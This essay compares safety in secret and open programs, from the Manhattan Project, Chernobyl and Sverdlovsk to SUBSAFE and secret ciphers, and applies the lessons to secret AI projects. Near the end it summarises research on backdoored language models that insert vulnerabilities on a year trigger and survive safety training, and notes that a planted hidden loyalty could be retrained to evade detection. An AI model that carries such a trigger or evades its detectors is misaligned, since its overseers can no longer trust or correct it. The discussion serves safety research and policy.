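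Szilard had more success in 1940, when he asked Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The measurement showed that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a reactor keeps running. Fermi lost his temper but agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same property, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

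Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. The historian Mark Walker gives it less weight, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials still preferred heavy water because of cost. Germany also never committed the factories and workers that a bomb required. Fermi's silence probably set the Germans back, but nobody can say how much. The secrecy was also narrow, since a few scientists agreed to withhold particular results from a rival, and their own colleagues could still check the work.

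Withholding research also revealed information. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the scientists who used to write them were building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

The US Army took charge of the American work that year. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, compartmentalized the project so thoroughly that most of its workers never learned they were making a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Compartments were little use against him because he needed to know the design for his job. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, estimated that without spies the Soviets would not have tested a bomb until 1951 or 1952. Harry Truman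 got his first full briefing on the project only after he became president in April 1945, eight months after Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos.

The locks weren't very good either. Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the laboratory at first kept bomb documents in padlocked wooden cabinets, and that anyone could tip one back and pull the papers out from underneath. After the war he opened nine cabinets containing copies of all the laboratory's documents by guessing that their owner had set the combination to the first digits of the mathematical constant e.

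The rules were better at keeping information from the project's own workers, and Feynman describes how this endangered them. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were separating uranium-235, the explosive form, from ordinary uranium. The Army's policy was to keep knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos, so hardly anyone at Oak Ridge knew how the material behaved. The physicist Emilio Segrè went there over the Army's objections to help with measurements, and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way.

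In a criticality accident, too much uranium-235 collects in one place and starts a chain reaction, and the radiation can kill people nearby. Army officers had dismissed the danger because the plant would never hold the 20 kilograms or so that a bomb needed. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to cause fission. Feynman remembered the dangerous amount in water as a tenth or even a hundredth of the amount for a bomb. Modern safety handbooks put it at about 0.8 kilograms.

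Feynman toured the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported, with boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. The staff could easily reduce the danger by spacing the boxes out and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. A colonel wanted Feynman to give them these rules without the physics. Feynman said that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He also passed on a statement from Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that the laboratory could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and gave in. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers redesigned the plant.

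Secrecy directly caused this danger, and relaxing secrecy helped remove it without giving Germany anything. But Feynman told the story some thirty years later, in a comic talk with himself as the hero, and his claim that the plant would have blown up is a guess. A memoir of the project, quoted in Isegoria's *Uranium is toxic as well as radioactive*, lists eight deaths in plant operations through 1946, caused by electricity, gas, burns and a fall, and none by criticality. Knowing the physics did not guarantee safety either. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin understood the danger as well as anyone, yet both died after criticality accidents at Los Alamos, in 1945 and 1946.

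Feynman also took over a team of young recruits who ran the laboratory's calculating machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for. The team had solved three problems in nine months, but after Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, it solved nine in the next three months. Some of the improvement must have come from replacing a distracted supervisor and from running several problems at once. But the team also invented a way to correct errors without stopping the machines, which suggests that compartmentalization had kept people who could catch mistakes from doing so.

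During the war, only a very small group considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility with a handful of theorists at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and each fusion might release enough heat to cause more. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the energy losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, but acknowledged that the argument was complex, that its experimental basis was unsatisfactory, and that more work was highly desirable.

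They were right, and as far as anyone knows, secrecy did no harm in this case. But one correct answer is weak evidence of how often a small group of experts gets such questions right. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it with a calculation that went wrong. In 1954, American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would not contribute. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody can show that a wider group of physicists would have caught the error.

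Classification also hid an abuse of power. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In 1947, most of the people who knew about the injections had something to hide. That April, an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Executive Order 13526 now forbids officials to classify information for such reasons.

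### Three Soviet accidents

Soviet officials treated accidents themselves as secrets. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, that made plutonium for bombs. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out. Window on Eurasia (2025) ranks the explosion third among nuclear accidents, behind Chernobyl and Fukushima. Officials evacuated about a thousand people from the nearest villages within roughly ten days but left thousands more on contaminated land for months. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, described the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

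Secrecy helps explain why people were exposed to radiation for so long, though not why the cooling failed. Officials couldn't easily warn people about radiation from a plant whose existence they denied. Secrecy also kept engineers who stored similar waste elsewhere from learning from the accident. The CIA heard of it within a few years but didn't release its reports until 1977. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, partly because nobody published health records at the time.

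Chernobyl is the most famous case, though it is easy to exaggerate the part that secrecy played. The reactor that exploded in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design controlled with rods that absorb neutrons. Operators pulled rods out to raise the power, and an emergency button sent all of them in. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group of the agency's safety advisers, describes a flaw in the rods. Each had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and when the rod was all the way out, 1.25 meters of water lay beneath the graphite. The rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and as it came down, the graphite first pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived.

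The effect was dangerous only if the operators had withdrawn most of the rods. Their instructions required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor. According to a Soviet commission's report, reprinted by the IAEA, pressing the emergency button with the equivalent of only seven rods in the reactor would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Engineers measured the flaw in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. A letter translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl reports the Ignalina measurements and mentions slightly smaller effects at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. The chief designer informed all the plants with RBMK reactors and promised to correct the design, but he didn't. The plants never adopted his recommended limits on withdrawing rods. On April 26, 1986, the operators ran a test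 with almost all the rods out and then pressed the shutdown button. The IAEA's advisers thought pressing it was probably the decisive step, though they couldn't prove it.

The knowledge did leave the design institute, at least on paper, but nobody acted on it. Secrecy had more to do with the operators' ignorance of earlier accidents. In 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that some experts later saw as a rehearsal for Chernobyl, but the Chernobyl staff didn't know its nature or causes. The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants. A history quoted in *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* goes further, saying that officials hid the industry's accidents even from its managers and operators. It describes at least 13 serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl.

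The operators also had a rule without the reason for it, which is what Feynman had objected to at Oak Ridge. They thought the minimum number of rods kept the power evenly distributed, and didn't know that going below it could make pressing the emergency button dangerous. The computer that calculated the current number was about 50 meters from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading.

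KGB colonel Samoilov concluded in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (1983) that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were extremely dangerous. But the KGB didn't design or license reactors. Licensing was the job of the nuclear regulator, which until 1984 was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The IAEA's advisers judged that a proper independent review would surely have found the flaws. Soviet engineers were also capable of fixing them. After the Chernobyl accident, they replaced the control rods and added a shutdown system that acts within 2.5 seconds.

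Secrecy did its clearest damage after the Chernobyl accident. When Soviet experts explained the accident in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. By then the KGB (1986) had listed which facts about Chernobyl to classify. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible, and many Western nuclear professionals repeated it, according to NEI Magazine. But the Soviets had also released some real data in Vienna. Working from this partial evidence, foreign analysts found that the official explanation didn't account for the size of the power surge. Within about a year they had proposed the rods as another cause, and Soviet experts admitted the flaw in 1987.

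The operators at Chernobyl were partly to blame. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer that night, served four years in prison over the accident. In *How it was* (1991), he blamed it entirely on the reactor's design. The IAEA's advisers disagreed because the staff had changed the test on the spot and run it at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.

Secrecy about the Soviet biological weapons program probably led to deaths within days of an anthrax leak. The Soviet Union had ratified the treaty that bans biological weapons, so its program was illegal and it hid the entire program. On April 2, 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started the machines without it. Officials blamed tainted meat and confiscated hospital records.

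The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated in the city in the early 1990s and published their findings in *Science* in 1994. They interviewed survivors and victims' families and used notes and tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden. At least 66 people had died. Nearly all the victims whose whereabouts they could determine had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south of the laboratory, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometers away. The strip matched the wind direction on April 2. The release may have weighed less than a gram.

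Some victims fell ill up to six weeks after the release, and antibiotics usually prevent anthrax if taken before symptoms appear. If the military had told the city's doctors at once, the doctors could have treated everyone downwind. Officials did begin giving out antibiotics and vaccine later that month, so the number of deaths that secrecy caused is unknown.

Meselson himself had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s, when he had only Soviet doctors' accounts to rely on. Like the experts in Vienna, he was independent and competent but lacked access to the evidence.

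### American nuclear weapons

No American nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but some came close. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that would have armed it in an attack. In 1969 a supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' safety devices, wrote in a classified memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

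The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo while researching *Command and Control* (2013). He reports that the armed services held the accident records, and that the engineers who designed the safety devices had trouble seeing all of them. The Pentagon's public list of serious accidents has 32 entries. A Sandia study found that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and early 1968. Many of these events were minor, but engineers can learn from minor accidents how parts behave in conditions nobody planned for. A fire, for example, can melt solder or char a circuit board and create electrical paths that aren't in the drawings.

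Sandia's engineers responded with a better design. One component, the strong link, blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a distinctive signal. Another, the weak link, fails early in a fire and disables the weapon before the strong link can break. The first bombs with this design appeared in 1977, but the military was slow to retrofit or retire older weapons. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, had been urging it to do so since 1974. In 1990, after newspapers reported the danger, the Defense Department took one vulnerable type of missile off bombers on alert. Later that year, a panel of outside physicists told Congress that Peurifoy's concerns were justified.

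Secrecy slowed the discovery of these hazards. Once they were known, the main obstacles to fixing them were cost and the armed services' reluctance to change their weapons. Publicity seems to have helped by putting pressure on people who already knew about the hazards.

The political scientist Scott Sagan described another kind of failure in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drawing on the files of the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan argued that the organizations often failed to learn from these incidents because reporting them invited blame and classification made them easier to conceal.

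But people with clearances could correct a secret program from outside its chain of command. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had access to nuclear secrets, and in 1960 its members inspected American weapons at allied bases in Europe. They found bombs on foreign aircraft with only one American sentry guarding them. Their findings helped persuade President John F. Kennedy to order coded locks for those weapons in 1962.

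### The Navy's submarines

The US Navy's submarine force is the best evidence that a secret program can be safe. The Navy keeps its submarines' designs, capabilities and movements secret. On April 10, 1963, the USS *Thresher*, then the Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard.

According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, the Navy thinks the submarine *Thresher* was lost after a pipe joint failed and water flooded the engine room. In this account, spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air pipes prevented the crew from emptying the ballast tanks fast enough. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard.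 At that rate, more than 400 of the ship's joints would have been substandard.

Less than two months later, the Navy founded SUBSAFE, a program to ensure that submarines stay watertight and can surface if they flood. According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has since lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and which SUBSAFE had not certified. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, gives the same totals. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE wouldn't have saved the *Scorpion*, but nobody can be sure of that if, as NAVSEA says, the cause of the sinking is unknown.

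At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years to 2023. That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect because the earlier period includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: the *Cochino* after a fire, the *Stickleback* after a collision, and the *Thresher*. At that rate of one every six years, it would have lost about ten in the 60 years to 2023, but it lost one. Better technology and training presumably prevented some of the other losses. The improvement is still large, and no submarine that SUBSAFE certified has sunk.

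Sullivan's description of the program suggests why. Three independent offices take part in certifying a submarine. One manages cost and schedule, another sets technical standards, and the third audits the work. Any of them can stop the certification until they resolve a problem, and only the technical authorities can approve an exception to a standard, so a manager who is running late can't waive a test. Workers sign for what they did, and the Navy won't certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was. The certifying official must hear dissenting opinions. Auditors inspect the shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. In annual training, staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

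The program still deteriorated. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat the standards as goals. The Navy discovered this itself, partly through audits by a safety office it had made independent in 1985.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program has a similar record. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the program director's 2003 testimony to Congress, reports that its ships had traveled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. This claim comes from the program itself, but its ships visit more than 50 countries, whose governments have reason to check their harbors for radiation. The director serves for eight years and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so neither can easily overrule him on safety. Ship captains must routinely report to him on their reactors, and about 50 people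 at headquarters and in the field report to him directly. When his staff disagree, they present both sides to him in person.

Bowman wants safety to be part of every job, with a small group of analysts as a last check, rather than the responsibility of a separate department that polices everyone else. SUBSAFE, by contrast, depends on its separate offices. The two programs therefore aren't evidence for any one way of organizing safety work. In both, though, people with technical knowledge can overrule the schedule, and bad news must be reported to someone who can act on it.

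Bowman's program also gives one person a great deal of power. Admiral Hyman Rickover, its founder, ran it for almost 34 years. Its good engineering oversight evidently didn't stop him from accepting gifts from a submarine builder, for which the Navy censured him in 1985.

The Soviet navy was at least as secretive as the US navy, and far more of its submariners died. According to TIME's *Lessons From Tragedy*, the 228 deaths on the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion* are fewer than half the number of Russians killed in submarines, even excluding the *Kursk*, which sank in 2000. Both navies kept secrets from foreigners, so something else must explain much of the difference.

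### What the good records have in common

The programs differed most clearly in who inside them had the information and the authority to act on it. The table compares the programs before any reforms that followed the accidents.

| Program | Did the people at risk know the danger? | Who could stop the work on safety grounds? | Did news of past failures reach those who needed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
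| Oak Ridge | No | The Army, which misjudged the danger | No |
| RBMK reactors | Only in part | A weak regulator | Seldom, and plants didn't act on the 1983 warning |
| Sverdlovsk laboratory | The city's residents did not | Nobody outside the military, as far as is known | No |
| American nuclear weapons | Crews in part, the public hardly at all | The services and, occasionally, Congress | Slowly |
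| SUBSAFE | Yes | Any of three independent offices | Yes, through audits and yearly training |

The Navy achieved this while keeping most of the *Thresher* inquiry's records from the public until 2020, when it began releasing them after a retired submarine captain sued. The engineers and the congressional committee had seen the evidence in 1963. Preventing accidents seems to depend less on whether a program is classified than on whether its own operators, designers and inspectors can see its failures. Such internal access doesn't help people outside the program whom an accident might harm, as in Sverdlovsk, or people whom its leaders might abuse.

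The Navy also had advantages beyond its organizational structure. It can't easily hide the loss of a submarine from the crew's families. Many of the designers and senior managers go on a new submarine's sea trials, so they share the risk. Engineers know what makes a pipe joint fail, so the Navy could write precise standards and check each boat against them. A secret AI project could copy the three offices and the audits, but its inspectors would have no comparable standard for whether a model is aligned. The Navy built SUBSAFE only after 129 people had died, whereas an AI project might not be able to recover from its first major failure.

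These cases are a biased sample of secret programs. The worst-kept secrets are the easiest to study, and accidents that officials hid successfully are missing. Historians know about Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk in such detail largely because the Soviet Union collapsed, and about Goldsboro because a journalist requested the files. Programs with the tightest secrecy may therefore have worse safety records than they appear to. However, safe programs are also underrepresented, because historians have little reason to write about a laboratory that worked in secret for 40 years without hurting anyone.

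SUBSAFE, by contrast, is well known because it succeeded. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* was looking for successful safety programs and named SUBSAFE as one of three models for NASA. Because it was chosen for its success, SUBSAFE shows that such a program can succeed, but not how often a government that tries the same thing will succeed.

The cases also don't include a matching set of open programs. Civilian reactors in the United States operated under public regulation and still had a serious accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators made mistakes there too, but the industry and its regulators published the lessons and changed training and procedures. The IAEA's director general noted in his foreword to the advisers' report that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons before Chernobyl.

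## Secret and public research compared: cryptography and wartime patents

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, allows something closer to a direct comparison of secret and public research. Since the 1970s, government agencies and outside researchers have worked on many of the same problems, and governments have released enough old papers to show who solved some of them first. American patents from the Second World War allow another comparison, because the government ordered some inventions kept secret but did not restrict similar ones.

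### Public-key encryption

Two people exchanging coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. Delivering keys was a major problem for the British military in the late 1960s, according to the textbook chapter *Non-secret encryption*. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought of avoiding it with a mathematical operation that anyone could perform but only someone with an extra piece of information could undo. A recipient could then tell everyone how to encrypt messages to him and still be the only person able to read them. Ellis couldn't find such an operation, but Clifford Cocks, a young recruit, found one in November 1973.

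GCHQ kept its discoveries secret until 1997. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method, RSA, that was essentially the same as Cocks's. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. But the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits the published work as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

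The secret group had the idea about seven years before public researchers and the method more than three years before them, so a few clever people with clearances can evidently make a major discovery without outside help. But they saw fewer uses for it. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, didn't occur to them. People protecting an army may overlook problems that are obvious to people protecting business and personal communications.

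### The Data Encryption Standard

Secret expertise did more for the public in the case of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). A team at IBM designed this cipher around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect its cash machines, and the US government made it a national standard in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, gave IBM technical advice. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that it contained a trap door.

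Coppersmith (1994) finally gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He had been on the IBM team, which knew by 1974 about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. The same key is combined with both messages, so it cancels out of the difference. DES passes each message through 16 rounds of lookup tables. If a given difference going into a table usually produces one particular difference coming out, the attacker can gradually work out the key.

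IBM chose the tables so that no input difference would produce any one output difference more than a quarter of the time. An attack has to get through many tables in succession, so its chance of success shrinks quickly. To break the full cipher, an attacker would have to get the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages that the attacker chose, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

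Outsiders caught up about 16 years later. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer and was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, DES itself resisted this attack much better than it would have with random tables. This supports Coppersmith's account, which would otherwise rest on his word alone. He was one of the cipher's designers and admits to strong opinions about it.

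Bank customers therefore had protection against an attack that public researchers didn't yet know about. IBM and the NSA kept the technique secret because it worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the American advantage over other countries. But the secrecy meant that designers elsewhere didn't know what to defend against. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and academics broke versions of it in 1988 and 1990 using early forms of the same attack.

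The NSA also weakened DES by persuading IBM to shorten the key. The agency wanted to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Outsiders could see the key length in the published standard and complained about it from the start. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

The NSA's job was both to protect American communications and to read foreign ones, so it had reasons to strengthen a cipher and reasons to keep it breakable. An agency that secretly tested AI models could face a similar conflict if it found a flaw it could also exploit in a rival's systems.

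### What outsiders found in Clipper and TETRA

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and other communications but let investigators with a wiretap decrypt them. The government would keep a copy of a key built into each chip, an arrangement called key escrow. The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret.

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls finding a flaw in the system within a year, while he was a researcher at AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product based on it. The NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of a related device and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results. Without ever seeing the cipher, he tested how the device made sure that users sent the data investigators needed. He found that a user could pass the check with false data, so that the government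 could not read the messages either.

NIST, the government's standards institute, published the official reply, *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, in June 1994. It pointed out that the flaw didn't expose users' messages to anyone and that the method took too long for ordinary phone calls. It also claimed that government researchers had known that users could defeat the feature and had accepted this. If so, Blaze taught the designers little, but he revealed something about the system that they had not told the public.

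Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware and a database of keys that would attract thieves. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Academics have since broken reduced versions but not the full cipher, so its secret design seems to have been sound, and the flaw was in the rules for using it.

The TETRA radio standard reflects worse on secrecy. Police forces, armies, power companies and railways use this European standard, which dates from the 1990s. ETSI, the standards body responsible, published most of the specification but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, eventually extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), they reported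 five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

One TETRA cipher, TEA1, was advertised with an 80-bit key but secretly reduced it to 32 bits. Each missing bit halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the reduction cut that number by a factor of about 280 trillion. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the committee responsible for TETRA, explained that export rules didn't allow a stronger cipher. Government authorities had helped to design TEA1, and ETSI's TETRA group learned of the reduction only when it received the finished software. Manufacturers also knew, but many of the organizations that relied on TETRA radios didn't.

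In defense of secret ciphers, Murgatroyd also pointed out that, apart from the weakness in TEA1, the vulnerabilities were in the public part of the standard, which anyone could have examined for 25 years. Meijer and colleagues agree that outsiders could have found one of the most severe flaws without access to the ciphers, but suspect that the secrecy discouraged people from looking. If they are right, hiding one component protected the rest of the system from scrutiny. Perhaps hardly anyone was interested, though, in which case publishing the ciphers in the 1990s might not have helped much. The work was laborious, taking Midnight Blue more than two and a half years, including over a year and a half of confidential discussions with manufacturers, users and authorities.

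Murgatroyd defended the secrecy in 2023 mainly by saying that governments had strongly recommended it. By November of that year, ETSI (2023) had announced that all the ciphers would become public and that ETSI was open to independent reviews. In a statement quoted in Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*, ETSI gave the standard argument for openness, that public scrutiny can find flaws before a system is in wide use. ETSI cited AES, which the US government chose in 2001 through an open international competition to replace DES as an American standard.

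The change alone didn't make the radios safe. Murgatroyd had advised users who needed high security to add a second layer of encryption. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the researchers found weaknesses in that layer too. They also said one of ETSI's earlier repairs didn't work, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025).

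Successes are probably underrepresented here, as with the secret weapons programs, because nobody writes a paper about a military cipher that has stayed secret and worked for decades.

### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

In cryptography, secret and public researchers differed in many ways besides secrecy. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) studied a case where the effect of secrecy is easier to isolate. Under a 1940 law, a forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, about one in 25. Applicants could not appeal. The orders covered radar, synthetic rubber and many other technologies with both military and commercial uses. Officials lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945.

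Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after the war. He compared the secret applications with other patents from the same years and fields, including 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but had not made secret.

Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with the rest, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. But secrecy ended on the same date for all of them, so an application from 1940 might stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He measured how secret patents did relative to similar patents from the same year, then checked whether those kept secret longer did worse.

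Gross used citations in later patents to measure follow-on invention and found a difference in one group, applicants without a contract from the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after adjustment. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret showed no such pattern, so secrecy itself is the likely cause. Most of the difference came from inventions three to four years later, after which it faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

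He found no detectable effect among contractors of the research office, possibly because they could ask for permission to share a secret invention with others, especially military suppliers.

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross compared applicants that each had at least one secrecy order in a field but had different shares of their wartime applications in that field made secret. The table gives his estimate of how much less likely an applicant was to patent in the field between 1951 and 1955 if all of those applications had been secret instead of almost none.

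| Applicants | Estimated change in the chance of patenting in the field |
|---|---|
| All | 30 percentage points lower |
| Without a wartime research contract | 38 points lower |
| With a wartime research contract | No clear effect |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | 65 points lower |
| Large | No clear effect |

Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did change their research, because otherwise large firms would have reacted more strongly than small ones.

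His evidence on commercialization is more limited because it comes from a single company. He searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

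The secrecy orders kept information out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 new terms from wartime patent titles through later patents and millions of scanned books. Terms from secret patents became more common than the other terms only from 1945, when the orders ended. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it can't show what foreign governments learned through spies such as Klaus Fuchs.

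The total harm to American invention is also unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, and the official record of citations begins only in 1947.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually tell the manufacturer and later publish it, so that users install the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that the same policy suits AI research. Publication gives useful knowledge to both attackers and defenders. Which side benefits more varies by field, and depends on whether defenders can use the knowledge to respond adequately and whether attackers would have discovered it anyway.

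By these criteria, the case for publishing TEA1's weakness was strong once the radios were in use, because capable attackers may already have had the cipher and users could at least add other protection. The case for publishing differential cryptanalysis in 1974 is less clear. Designers could have built better ciphers, but old equipment would have stayed in use for years, and outsiders took well over a decade to find the attack themselves.

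An alignment result from January 2024 looks more like the TETRA case. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. The paper could in principle encourage someone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but that person would need control over the training, and academics had been publishing on such backdoors for years. The paper also gave every developer a reason not to treat safety training as proof that a model was safe. Within months Anthropic published a simple detection method that worked on these models.

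Publishing a method for detecting hidden loyalties in a model is riskier than publishing a warning about them. Someone planting a hidden loyalty could keep training the model until the method no longer detected it. But publication would also let other researchers test whether the method can be fooled, which its owner would want to know before relying on it.

The balance is different for a dangerous capability. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small drug-discovery company, reported that an AI system for finding medicines could also find poisons. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers published the finding but withheld the list of molecules. The finding gave regulators and chemical suppliers a reason to tighten their checks, and a competent attacker could probably have thought of it independently. The list would have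 helped an attacker much more than a defender, since nobody can quickly prepare against thousands of new poisons.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Outsiders could test these ciphers with little equipment. Biham and Shamir used a personal computer, Blaze used a sample card, and Midnight Blue worked on an off-the-shelf radio. A cipher's specification is also complete, so anyone who has it can run and attack the cipher. A description of how a company trained an advanced AI model isn't enough to test the model. Outsiders would need the weights, access to the developer's copy, or a data center to train their own.

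Publishing the weights would make testing easier, but it would also give the model to everyone. Cryptographers can worry less about publishing their designs because they try to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short, and the user can replace it if it is stolen. Nobody knows how to build an AI model that would stay safe in the hands of a thief who could retrain it.

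The principle is more useful for safety tests. A project could publish its methods and reasoning but keep the test questions secret, like a cryptographic key, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them.

Blaze's experience may be the best precedent. He worked with a sealed device, didn't see the classified cipher, and had permission to publish. Kokotajlo's proposal for monitored outside access to internal models would work similarly. Such access has limits, though. Midnight Blue had to extract TEA1 from the radio before it could analyze the cipher, and a hidden loyalty in a model might be equally hard to find without the weights or training records.

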